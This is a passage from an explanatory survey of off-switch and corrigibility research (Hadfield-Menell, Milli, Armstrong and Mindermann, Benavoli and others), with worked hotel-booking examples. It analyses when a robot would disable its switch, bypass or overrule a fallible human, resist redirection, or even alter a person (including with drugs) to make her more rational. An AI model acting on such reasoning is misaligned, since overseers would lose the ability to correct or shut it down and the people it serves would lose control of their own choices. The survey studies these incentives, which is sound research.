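A gain that small matters because the game assumes that asking causes no inconvenience. Suppose the time and trouble of answering Rob's question lowers Alice's payoff by 1. In the first version, deferring is then worth 17, still well above the 10 from booking at once. In the second, it is worth 39.5, and Rob does better by booking without asking her. The theorem establishes the sign of Δ when asking causes no inconvenience, but the size of Δ determines how much inconvenience there can be before Rob loses his incentive to defer.

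### How the gain grows with uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also look at robots whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It has a mean μ, which is the robot's best estimate of U, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how unsure the robot is. With a rational human, deferring is worth

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of its area to the left of that point. The human allows the action when U is positive, which has probability Φ(μ/σ). The first term is the value of deferring if she allowed actions that often but chose them at random. The second is the value added by her allowing the good actions and stopping the bad ones.

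The formula follows from a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. If f is the rational human's policy, its average is Φ(μ/σ), which gives the first term. The policy changes only at U = 0, where it jumps from 0 to 1, so its average slope is the probability density of U at zero, φ(μ/σ)/σ. Multiplying this density by σ² gives the second term.

With a mean of 10, acting at once is always worth 10, and deferring is worth more the less sure the robot is:

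| Standard deviation σ | Chance that the action is bad | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 16% | 10.83 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 31% | 13.96 | 3.96 |
| 40 | 40% | 21.45 | 11.45 |

At σ = 20, the first term of the formula is 6.91 and the second is 7.04. At σ = 5, they are 9.77 and 0.27. The robot with σ = 5 almost always gets permission, so it learns little from asking.

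Δ also depends on how far the mean is from zero. With σ fixed at 20, Δ is 7.98 at a mean of 0, 3.96 at a mean of 10 or −10, and 0.17 at a mean of 40. When the mean is negative, the robot's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off, so deferring is valuable because the human may allow a plan that the robot would have dropped. The incentive to defer is therefore strongest when the robot has no idea whether its plan is better than doing nothing, and it shrinks as the robot becomes surer either way.

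### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a result about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that if an experiment is free, a person who maximises expected utility should never prefer to decide without seeing the result.

The first version of the hotel example shows why. Each entry below is the probability of Alice's answer multiplied by the average value of Rob's choice given that answer.

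| Rob's choice | Alice approves | Alice refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 18 | −8 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice for each answer | 18 | 0 | 18 |

If Rob decides before hearing from her, it has to pick one row and accept both entries, for a total of at most 10. If it decides afterwards, it can take the best entry in each column, for a total of 18.

The general proof uses the same table with any number of choices and results. Write g(k, j) for the entry that belongs to result k and choice j. Then

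Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j).

The left side adds up the best entry in every column, and the right side is the best total any single row can reach. No entry can be larger than the best in its column, so the left side is at least as large. The two sides are equal only if one choice is best whatever the experiment shows. In the off-switch game, this happens when the robot is already sure the action is good, or sure it is bad.

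Good wrote his note in reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of Good's answer in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and L. J. Savage had proved another in 1954. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes a closely related argument that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931.

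Skyrms sets out the theorem's conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The experiment must be free and must not change anything that matters to the decision. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is dry and so uses it up. The decision-maker must also be certain that she will update her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. Neth doubts that real AI systems would meet conditions of this kind.

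Deferring also differs from Good's experiment in that the robot is bound by the human's answer, whereas Good's decision-maker sees the result and then chooses freely. This makes no difference if the human is rational, because the robot would choose what she chose. Neth points out that it does matter once her answer may be misleading, since the robot could then have reason to hear the answer but not to be bound by it.

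Good's theorem also does not favour the off switch over other sources of information. Suppose Rob could learn for certain from Alice's old hotel reviews whether she would like the room. Rob could prevent her from interfering, read the reviews and book only if she would be pleased, and this would also be worth 18. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's reply is the only source of information about U, and they warn that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

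### A person and a lightning strike

Suppose there is a 40% chance that lightning will cut Rob's power before it books the first hotel, the same as the chance that Alice would refuse. If Rob waits to see whether the storm strikes, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 10 from booking at once. Rob therefore has a reason to book early or find a backup battery. Waiting for Alice has an expected value of 18, even though she is just as likely to stop the booking.

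Lightning, unlike Alice, is as likely to stop a good booking as a bad one. A power cut leaves Rob's estimate of the hotel at 10, so Rob would book it as soon as the power returned. Alice stops only bad bookings, so her refusal lowers the estimate to −20. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said the incentive requires both that the robot is uncertain how good its action is and that shutdown is correlated with the action being bad, which it isn't when lightning causes the shutdown.

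This result holds for any shutdown that happens at random. If the robot stays on with probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U]. Waiting is therefore never worth more than the better of switching off (0) and acting at once (E[U]), and it is worth the same only in special cases, such as when the robot is certain to stay on.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues is essentially this random version of the game. The agent in that problem has a fixed utility function and treats the button press as an event with a given probability, unrelated to how good its plan is. This would explain why Soares and colleagues could at best make the agent indifferent to the button.

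Hadfield-Menell, in *The Off Switch*, a set of slides on the same research, describes this as a choice between two kinds of failure. If the fixed reward for acting is higher than the reward for being off, the robot tries to prevent shutdown. If it is lower, the robot switches itself off and does no work. He considers three repairs:

- Designers could penalise the robot for switching itself off, but they would have to list in advance every bad action that the penalty should cover.
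- They could make the robot believe that shutdown always happens at the right moment. If the belief is true, it is unclear why they need the switch, and if it is false, the robot has a wrong model of the world.
- They could make the robot indifferent to shutdown, but it would then have no positive reason to keep the switch working.

On his account, the designers need a robot that values shutdown differently when a person causes it. The off-switch game provides this without a special rule. Being off is worth 0 regardless of the cause, but when a rational human presses the switch, the robot can also infer that the alternative was worth less than 0.

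### Why the robot does not switch itself off

In this game, a robot that is unsure whether its plans are any good has no reason to switch itself off to be safe, because a rational human will stop any harmful plan it proposes. Suppose the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −60 to 40. Booking it is worth −10 on average, so if Rob could not ask, it would switch itself off. If Rob defers, there is a 40% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 20 on average, so deferring is worth 8. Switching itself off would do as well as deferring only if Rob were certain that the booking was not worth making.

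The robot also gains nothing by provoking a press, unlike the agent that Soares and colleagues describe, which gets a large reward for obeying its button. In the off-switch game a press is worth 0, so a robot that deliberately proposes something terrible only loses the chance to do something useful.

### The cost of added uncertainty

Since Δ grows with the robot's uncertainty, a designer might want to make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the drawbacks of doing this, using the example of a designer who builds a robot for customers she has not met. She knows from market research how U varies across customers, and each customer also gives the robot a noisy indication of their own U. The designer can program the robot to treat this indication as less reliable than it is, which leaves the robot less sure what the customer wants and strengthens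 its incentive to defer.

In the calculations, the robot was most valuable to customers when its uncertainty matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior. Uncertainty above that level still raised Δ but made the robot's work less valuable.

A change to the earlier coffee-and-tea example shows how this can happen. The robot's prior (0.6 for coffee, 0.4 for tea), the human's teapot habits and the value of the right drink (10) stay the same, but the wrong drink is now worth −2. The robot proposes one drink, and the human either accepts it or switches the robot off.

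A robot that interprets the teapot correctly proposes tea when it sees the teapot and coffee when it does not. It proposes the right drink on 86% of mornings, so its help is worth 8.6 on average. Its average Δ is only 0.14 × 2 = 0.28, because 14% of its proposals are wrong and she would lose only 2 if the robot served the wrong drink without asking. If the designer makes the robot ignore the teapot, it proposes coffee every morning, with a 40% chance of being wrong. Δ rises to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, but the robot's help is now worth only 6 on average.

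The human can refuse a drink she doesn't want, but in this game she cannot make the robot propose the one she does want. Ignoring the teapot makes her worse off because the robot has to choose which drink to propose. If it could make only coffee, it would propose coffee whether or not it ignored the teapot, and she would still decide whether to accept.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the number of actions open to the robot and found that, with more actions, achieving a given incentive Δ to accept oversight meant a larger loss of value. They infer that this incentive is probably harder to create when a robot's decisions are more complex. A robot that runs a household has far more options than one choosing between two drinks, so a designer who relied on inflating its uncertainty would lose a lot of value.

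"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. It also suggests that robots built to accept shutdown will probably be less useful. That claim is too strong when the human is rational and getting an answer takes no time or effort. In that case, a robot with accurate beliefs loses nothing by deferring, and in the first hotel example it gains 8. The robot becomes less useful if it is made to believe that it knows less than it does.

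## When the human may press the button by mistake

Suppose a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. If the car had a fault, the toddler could hardly recognise it, let alone respond sensibly. It is also clear that the car should drive safely to the preschool. A press would therefore give the car very little evidence about what to do, and obeying it could leave the child stranded in traffic. The argument rests on the toddler's lack of judgement, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

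Theorem 1 assumes a human who never makes mistakes. Without that assumption, Δ can be negative, and the robot then does better by acting without consulting her or by switching itself off.

### Theorem 2

To study mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational human, who allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The noise level β has the same units as U. With β = 10, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 27% of the time, one worth 30 about 5% of the time, and one worth 50 less than 1% of the time. As β approaches 0, she becomes rational, and as β grows without limit, her probability of stopping any action approaches 50%.

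The robot's beliefs about U are again normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let C be the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is zero or more, the robot's best guess is to act, so C means that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would switch itself off, so C means that she lets it go ahead. Theorem 2 is then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better.

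The proof starts from the identity for normal distributions in the last section, which makes deferring worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. The next step is to subtract the value of the best alternative:

- If μ ≥ 0, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. This leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability of a press.
- If μ < 0, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. This leaves σ²E[π′] + μE[π], where E[π] is the probability of permission and μ equals −|μ|.

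Both results match the theorem. The published proof swaps these two cases, but the error does not affect the theorem.

The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is what it gains because her decision depends on U. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to the value of the action. If E[π′] is negative, she is, on average, more likely to stop better actions, so the robot never gains by deferring to her.

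For the noisily rational human, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. The numerator is small when the robot can almost always predict her answer, and dividing by β makes the average slope smaller when she is very noisy.

The table shows Δ, calculated from the theorem, for two robots that both expect their action to be worth 10. One is fairly sure of this (σ = 5) and the other is not (σ = 20).

| Noise β | Chance that she stops an action worth 10 | Δ if σ = 5 | Δ if σ = 20 |
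|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.04 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 27% | −2.31 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 38% | −3.50 | 0.00 |
| No limit | 50% | −5.00 | −5.00 |

The zero in the third row is exact. When μ is positive, deferring beats acting if U is negative on average in the cases where she presses. Multiplying the normal density by the chance of a press, 1 − π(U), gives a curve that is symmetric around zero except for a factor of e^((μ/σ² − 1/(2β))U). If the bracket in the exponent is negative, the curve leans towards bad actions and the robot should defer. The same reasoning works in reverse when μ is negative, so the robot defers exactly when

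β < σ²/(2|μ|).

The limit is 20 for the unsure robot but only 1.25 for the confident one. At that lower limit, the human would wrongly stop an action worth 10 about once in 3,000 times. The car with the toddler is an extreme case, with a small σ and a very large β. If μ is 0, there is no limit, and the robot defers to anyone who does better than chance.

### A robot that is certain

If the robot is certain of U, the general formula for Δ becomes

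Δ = −U(1 − π(U)) if U ≥ 0, and Δ = Uπ(U) if U < 0.

The published paper also swaps these two cases. Neither expression can be positive, and for any U other than zero, Δ is zero only if the human is sure to make the right choice. Suppose the robot knows that an action is worth 10 and that there is a 1% chance the human will stop it by mistake. Deferring is worth 9.9, so Δ is −0.1. A robot that is certain of U therefore does worse by deferring to anyone who errs, however rarely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion and write that such a robot should take steps to prevent the human's mistakes.

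A 1% error rate gives the robot only a weak reason to bypass the human, and even a small disadvantage of disabling the switch could outweigh it. But the expected loss from deferring grows with the value of the action. If the action is worth 10,000, the same 1% chance of a mistake makes that loss 100.

### How many mistakes Rob can tolerate

Rob's beliefs in the hotel examples are not normally distributed, but we can easily add mistakes. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad.

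In the first example, the booking is worth between −40 and 60. Good hotels added 18 to the value of deferring when the human was rational. Now she rejects them with probability ε, so they add 18(1 − ε). She also approves bad hotels with probability ε, which adds −8ε. Deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, compared with 10 for booking at once, so Rob defers as long as ε is below 8/26, or about 31%.

In the second case, the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking at once is worth 40, so deferring is better only if Alice's error rate ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If Alice is wrong one time in 20, Rob would therefore ask her about the first hotel but not about the second.

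With ε = 5%, if Alice presses the button for the first hotel, its expected value falls from 10 to about −16. If she presses it for the second, the expected value falls only from 40 to about 11. Rob would then think it 68% likely that Alice dislikes the second hotel, but he would still want to book it, because its value to her could be no lower than −10 and as high as 90. Rob has a reason to stop only if a press brings the expected value below zero, which is also the condition for deferring to Alice in the first place.

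When a robot expects its plan to be good, only one of the two kinds of mistake can give it a reason to get round the switch, which is pressing the switch when the plan is good. If Alice never refuses a good hotel but approves a bad one with probability ε, deferring about the first hotel is worth 18 − 8ε. This never falls below the 10 that Rob expects from booking without asking, so he loses nothing by asking her. If she instead refuses good hotels with probability ε and never approves bad ones, deferring is worth 18 − 18ε, which falls below 10 when ε exceeds about 44%.

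Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula of this kind, which does not need normal beliefs or a particular noise curve. It uses five numbers:

- p⁺ is the probability that the action is good (U ≥ 0), which also fixes the probability p⁻ = 1 − p⁺ that it is bad.
- e⁺ and e⁻ are the average values of good and bad actions.
- r⁺ and r⁻ are the probabilities that the human answers correctly when the action is good and when it is bad.

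Deferring is worth p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻. The robot prefers to act without asking her when

p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻ > 0,

which means that her mistaken presses would cost more than her correct presses would save. Setting both r⁺ and r⁻ to 1 − ε gives the hotel figures above.

Wängberg and colleagues want a fully game-theoretic model, in which every player is rational. They therefore replace a human who errs 5% of the time with a rational player whose goal is chosen at random. In 95% of cases she maximises her real utility, and in the other 5% she maximises its opposite. The robot does not know which goal she has. In the second case the players have opposite interests, so Wängberg and colleagues say the game can involve conflict, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as purely cooperative.

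They present the five numbers as sufficient for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality. This is too strong because the formula multiplies the human's average accuracy by the action's average value. That is correct only if her accuracy on good actions does not depend on how good they are, and her accuracy on bad actions does not depend on how bad they are. A noisily rational human does not meet this condition, since she makes most of her mistakes on actions that are only slightly good or bad.

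Suppose that, for the second hotel, Alice is noisily rational with β = 6.6. She then wrongly refuses about 5% of good hotels and wrongly approves about 33% of bad ones. The value of deferring calculated from the five numbers is 38.3, which implies that Rob should book without asking. The true value is almost exactly 40, the same as booking at once. Asking Alice is therefore about as good as booking at once, even though she is wrong about 8% of the time overall. When her mistakes were equally likely at all stakes, the limit was 1.2%. A robot deciding whether to defer needs to know which mistakes people make as well as how often they make them.

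### A human who first states her preferences

In these models, the robot starts with some beliefs about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier step in which the robot forms those beliefs from what the human tells it. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts on it.

In one example, a person wants a good risotto. She sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as preferring 6.5 units of butter to 3.5. From these, the robot estimates how much she would like any amount of butter, using a Gaussian process, a method that also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The robot then considers replacing her usual recipe with a new one. It can make the new recipe at once, keep the usual one, or defer to her. If it defers, she compares the two recipes, with some random error,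 and either allows the change or switches the robot off.

Benavoli and colleagues assume that both players know the robot's prior and the size of her errors, that she reports her comparisons honestly, and that sending them takes no effort. Their main theorem covers four cases:

| | The robot is certain of her utility | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She is rational | Deferring is at least as good as the alternatives | Deferring is always optimal |
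| She makes random errors | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the size of her errors and of the robot's uncertainty |

These results agree with those from 2017, but the robot's uncertainty now comes from a learning method that people use in practice. The theorem gives the value of deferring in terms of what that method has learned.

They then add a penalty for sending messages. As in the hotel examples, the robot should defer only if the human's answer is worth more than the penalty, so a robot that is certain of her utility now never defers, even if she is rational. They conclude that a person who values her off switch should not penalise the robot for communicating with her.

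Another version replaces random errors with a limit on what she can tell apart. If two recipes differ by less than some threshold, she cannot rank them and selects both. Benavoli and colleagues then represent the result of deferring as a pair of values, one for each recipe, and subtract a small penalty from both for her imprecision. The robot needs a rule for comparing this pair with a single number. A cautious rule uses the lower value. A more generous rule uses the higher, which makes an uncertain robot defer more readily.

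This changes the result for a robot that is certain of what she wants. Under random errors, deferring to her was never optimal, however far apart the recipes were. Now the robot should still not defer when the recipes are too close for her to rank, but deferring does no harm when they are further apart, because she then always chooses correctly. The robot can therefore accept her decisions on important matters if she errs only on close calls.

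Benavoli and colleagues also let the human have several goals, such as taste and health, without a rule for trading one against another. The four results stay much the same, but the robot can now rank one option above another only when that option is better on every goal. Benavoli and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that such a robot will defer more often, since several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

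Finally, Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Three versions of the robot kept some measure of uncertainty, and all three deferred in some of the simulations. A fourth used only its single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. They therefore warn against building AI systems on models that do not represent uncertainty. The fourth version's behavior follows directly from their theorem, because a robot with only a best estimate acts as if it were certain but knows that the human makes mistakes. The simulations do not show how a trained system with a real off switch would behave.

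They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for describing an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. The description is odd, but it does not affect the numbers, because with only two options the wrong choice is always the worst one.

### Why the robot must know how people err

In each of these models, the robot knows how reliable the human is. Overestimating or underestimating that reliability can do harm. If Alice is wrong about the first hotel 5% of the time, deferring is worth 16.7, but if Rob believes she is wrong 35% of the time, he books without asking and she gets 10. If she is really wrong 40% of the time and Rob believes she is never wrong, he defers and she gets only 7.6.

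The robot also needs this estimate to learn what the human wants. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) describes a robot that infers a person's reward function badly because it wrongly assumes she is rational when she demonstrates a task. A robot that has learned how noisy her demonstrations are can ask her to compare options instead, and so learn her preferences more accurately.

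In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a robot cannot learn both what people want and how they err from behaviour alone, however long it watches. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. The robot observes only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

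Suppose that Alice refuses every expensive hotel. At least three explanations fit:

- She dislikes expensive hotels and chooses rationally.
- She loves expensive hotels and always chooses the option she likes least.
- She has no preferences about hotels, and refusing them is just something she does.

All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her choose more hotels does not help. Ng and Russell describe a milder problem, in which many reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour, but a robot can often reduce that ambiguity by watching a person in new situations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot already knows what she would do in every situation, and it still cannot tell the explanations apart.

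Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and some of the simplest explanations by this measure are useless. One gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does, which makes all her behavior perfectly rational. Another gives her no preferences at all. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the correct explanation also produces an explanation that is about as simple as the original.

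They also argue that the correct explanation is probably much more complicated than the useless ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such differences. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, and the proofs cover only the useless explanations and the mirror image.

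The most worrying case for the off switch is that Alice always does the opposite of what is good for her. A press would then mean that the hotel is good, whereas a press from a rational Alice means that it is bad. A robot that believed she behaved this way would go ahead because she had told it to stop. Nothing in her behaviour rules this out, so the robot takes a press as a sign of a bad plan only because its designers assumed that people mostly press the switch for good reasons.

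Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", and they do not think that needing them makes the task hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A designer could try to find a small set of these and let the robot learn the rest. Looking at how someone reaches a decision might also help. In their example, a poker player stays in a hand either because she wants the money and likes the odds or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing to him. The move is the same, but in the first case she works from the cards and in the second from his manner. To use this difference, the robot would have to know what the steps in her thinking mean, which is itself a hard problem.

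Even a robot that models human error correctly could cause trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that can influence people has a reason to take control away from anyone who is not fully rational. If Alice is wrong about the first hotel 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 15.4. If Rob could make her a perfect judge of her own interests, deferring would be worth 18, so he would gain 2.6 by changing her, whether with better information or with drugs. Neither their model nor the off-switch game can represent a person's interest in making up her own mind.

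### The early debate about irrational preferences

Soon after CIRL appeared, researchers raised similar problems on online forums. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an early post, argues that some human failings, such as procrastination, do not fit a model of true preferences with noise added. If someone puts off a task every day, a robot that expects only random errors would infer that the person does not want to do it.

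Other contributors pointed out that the human in CIRL is assumed to play her part of the game perfectly. Suppose a woman would love to solve a puzzle but will give up without a hint. A robot that assumes perfect play takes her giving up as a sign that she does not care about the puzzle, so it never gives a hint if doing so takes any effort.

Circular preferences cause a different problem. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee. When she can choose from all three, she picks tea half the time, coffee a third of the time and juice the rest. A robot that offers her only coffee and tea sees her choose coffee and becomes confident that coffee is her favourite. If offering all three drinks takes slightly more trouble, the robot will never do it, so it will never see her pick tea more often than coffee.

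One reply was that these failings are minor, since we cannot expect an AI to work out what a person wants if she cannot do so herself. That may be fair for circular preferences, where there might be no right answer. The reply does not apply to the puzzle, where the woman knows what she wants and the robot misreads her.

A better reply was to have the robot assign a probability to each combination of what people want and how they think. It could then allow for the possibility that she wants to solve the puzzle but cannot. But another contributor noted that the right combination may be impossible to identify however much data the robot has, a difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann later made precise. The robot's conclusions would then depend on the probabilities its designers initially gave each combination.

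The contributors also disagreed about whether a CIRL robot would manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy. Defenders answered that the robot treats a person's preferences as fixed before it acts. If it also follows Bayes' rule, it cannot expect to shift its own estimate of them in a direction it chooses, so it has no reason to try. Critics replied that the robot could still misread the person's answers. If someone at gunpoint reports that she is perfectly happy, a robot that assumes people are always rational and truthful will conclude that she likes having a gun pointed at her.

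## How the reason to defer changes as the robot learns

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so the robot can't use what it learns about the human in later decisions. An assistant that works for the same person for months will hear hundreds of orders and corrections, each of which is evidence about θ. The gain from deferring should shrink as the robot learns, because it depends on the robot's uncertainty. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out how long a learning robot should keep following orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017).

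### Orders that the robot may disobey

At each step in their model, the human orders the robot to take a particular action, and the robot then chooses its own action. As in CIRL, both receive the same reward and only the human knows θ. Unlike the human in CIRL, she does not try to teach the robot, and her order depends only on the current situation and θ, not on what the robot believes. A rational human always orders the best action, while a noisily rational one sometimes orders a worse one, and β again measures the noise.

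Every action has features, which are numbers that describe it, such as a hotel's price or its distance from the station. θ gives each feature a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features. Milli and colleagues mostly study a simple version in which the robot's choices do not affect later situations, so only its knowledge of θ carries over from one step to the next.

They measure two things:

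- Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the human ordered.
- The autonomy advantage, α, is the average extra reward that the robot earns by choosing for itself instead of following the order. The paper's own symbol for it is Δ, but it is a different quantity from the gain from deferring.

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 100% and an α of zero. Any robot with a positive α must sometimes disobey.

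In the off-switch game, a robot that defers has to accept the human's decision about whether to switch it off. In the model by Milli and colleagues, the robot hears the human's order first and then decides whether to obey it. The model does not treat shutdown separately, but switching off could be one of the actions the human orders.

### Why obedience falls

Suppose Rob books a hotel for every trip Alice takes, and always has a choice between a quiet one and a central one. Alice has a lasting preference for one kind, which is worth 10 to her, while the other is worth 0. Rob initially considers the two preferences equally likely. Alice orders the kind she prefers 80% of the time and otherwise orders the other kind by mistake.

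Following every order would be worth 8 per trip. Rob does better by booking whichever kind she has ordered more often, counting the current order, and following it if there is a tie.

| Trip | Obedience | Value of Rob's booking | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 8.96 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 81% | 9.42 | 1.42 |
| 11 | 80% | 9.88 | 1.88 |
| In the long run | 80% | 10.00 | 2.00 |

On the third trip, Rob disobeys only if the first two orders agreed and the third is different, which happens 16% of the time. Ties make him slightly more obedient on even-numbered trips. In the long run he knows what Alice likes and ignores exactly the orders she gives by mistake.

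Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. The best robot acts on the mean of its posterior for θ. Its α is not negative at any step, because it can always obey and disobeys only when it expects to do better. If its estimate of θ converges on the truth, α rises to its maximum and obedience falls to the probability that the human's order is optimal.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proves that the best robot is blindly obedient only if the human is rational. A rational human always orders the best action for her true preferences, θ, so the robot can rule out every θ for which another action would have been better. Her order is then the best action under every θ that remains. This reasoning fails if she makes mistakes, and a designer who still insists on blind obedience gives up the chance of a robot that makes better choices than its owner.

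Their simulations had 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, with random weights and features. The robot earned more than a blindly obedient one and approached the highest possible α, while its obedience fell until it followed only the optimal orders. With a less rational human, α eventually rose higher, but more slowly, because her orders were poorer evidence of her preferences. Similarly, in the hotel example, if Alice orders correctly only 60% of the time, α on the third trip is 0.48, half the value calculated earlier, but it eventually approaches 4 instead of 2.

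The same learning makes Rob hard to redirect. Each order multiplies the odds of the preference it indicates by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so ten consecutive orders for quiet hotels make him almost certain that Alice prefers them. If she then starts ordering central ones, he overrules her nine times and complies on the tenth. This is correct if her preference never changes and her mistakes are independent, as the model assumes, but it is a serious fault if she has started to prefer central hotels. Rob would also treat an order to switch himself off as one more piece of evidence to weigh against a long record.

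Even a rational human may be unable to correct a robot quickly, as in the block-building task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive a general limit on how much one action can shift the beliefs of a robot that assumes she is an expert working alone. If her action is one of k equally good choices for her real goal and one of m equally good choices for the goal the robot suspects, seeing it multiplies the odds on her real goal by at most m/k, which is 2 in the block task. Assuming she is more rational does not raise this limit. A robot that reads her actions as deliberate signals can exceed it, but the human in Milli and colleagues' model sends no such signals.

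### The benefit of the doubt

Calculating the posterior mean can be very slow in complicated settings, so Milli and colleagues also consider estimates that are faster to compute. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and chooses the θ that makes the orders it has received most probable. After a single order, it therefore obeys if there is a θ under which that order was the right one. (Larger weights in θ always make the order look more probable, so the designer has to cap their size.) Milli and colleagues prove that if some robot that acts on an estimate of θ would follow the human's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would follow it too.

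A robot that uses its prior may not. Suppose that 90% of travellers prefer quiet hotels, that Rob knows this, and that Alice's first order is for a central one. If she orders correctly 80% of the time, the probability that she really wants a central hotel is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31,

so the best policy is to book a quiet one. A maximum-likelihood Rob books the central hotel, because somebody who likes central hotels is more likely to ask for one. He is more obedient than the best robot, but he will be wrong more often.

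The maximum-likelihood robot also doesn't need to know how noisy the human is. A different β multiplies all the weights in its estimate by the same number, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The best robot's choice can change with β. If Rob uses his prior and believes that Alice is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, the probability that she wants the central hotel rises to 0.68, and he obeys her. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational, and their result for the maximum-likelihood robot doesn't cover systematic mistakes such as procrastination.

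### Missing and surplus features

The theorems assume that the robot's model can represent the true θ. Suppose Alice is choosing among ten hotels and cares about both price and quiet, but Rob's model contains only price. Whatever weight he gives to price, he ranks either the cheapest or the most expensive hotel first. If she orders a quiet, mid-priced hotel, no weight makes it the best choice in his model, so he treats her order as a mistake and books a different hotel. Milli and colleagues call such an order dominated, and a robot that acts on its own estimate of θ will never follow one.

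In simulations, maximum-likelihood robots had either too few or too many features. Those with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and α could be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that simply did as she said. More orders do not fix this, because the robot cannot represent what she cares about.

Extra features had the opposite effect, making the robot more obedient. A robot that also considers the colour of the curtains can find a sensible reason for more of her orders. Its α was still positive and approached the maximum, because the robot can learn that the colour doesn't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to give a robot too many features rather than too few.

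The robot can also test whether its model lacks a feature. If a maximum-likelihood robot has all the features it needs and dominated orders are rare, it should follow almost any order that is the first it hears. The robot therefore starts by obeying every order for a trial period. It then checks, for each of those orders, whether it would have followed that order if it had heard no others. If the share it would have followed is well below 100%, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying every order permanently. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement.

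With a trial period of ten orders, this robot earned more than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and did just as well when none were missing. In the price-only example, Rob would soon notice that he would have rejected most of Alice's choices.

The test can miss smaller gaps, though, because it depends on finding orders that no θ could explain, and these disappear as the number of features approaches the number of actions. With ten actions and random features, nine features are enough to make every action the best one for some θ. The robot would then obey every order in the trial even though it lacked one of the ten features, possibly the one that matters most to the human.

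Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until then. Their evidence comes entirely from simulated humans, who never react to being overruled. A real person whose orders were ignored might repeat them, change them or get rid of the robot.

### Repeating the off-switch game

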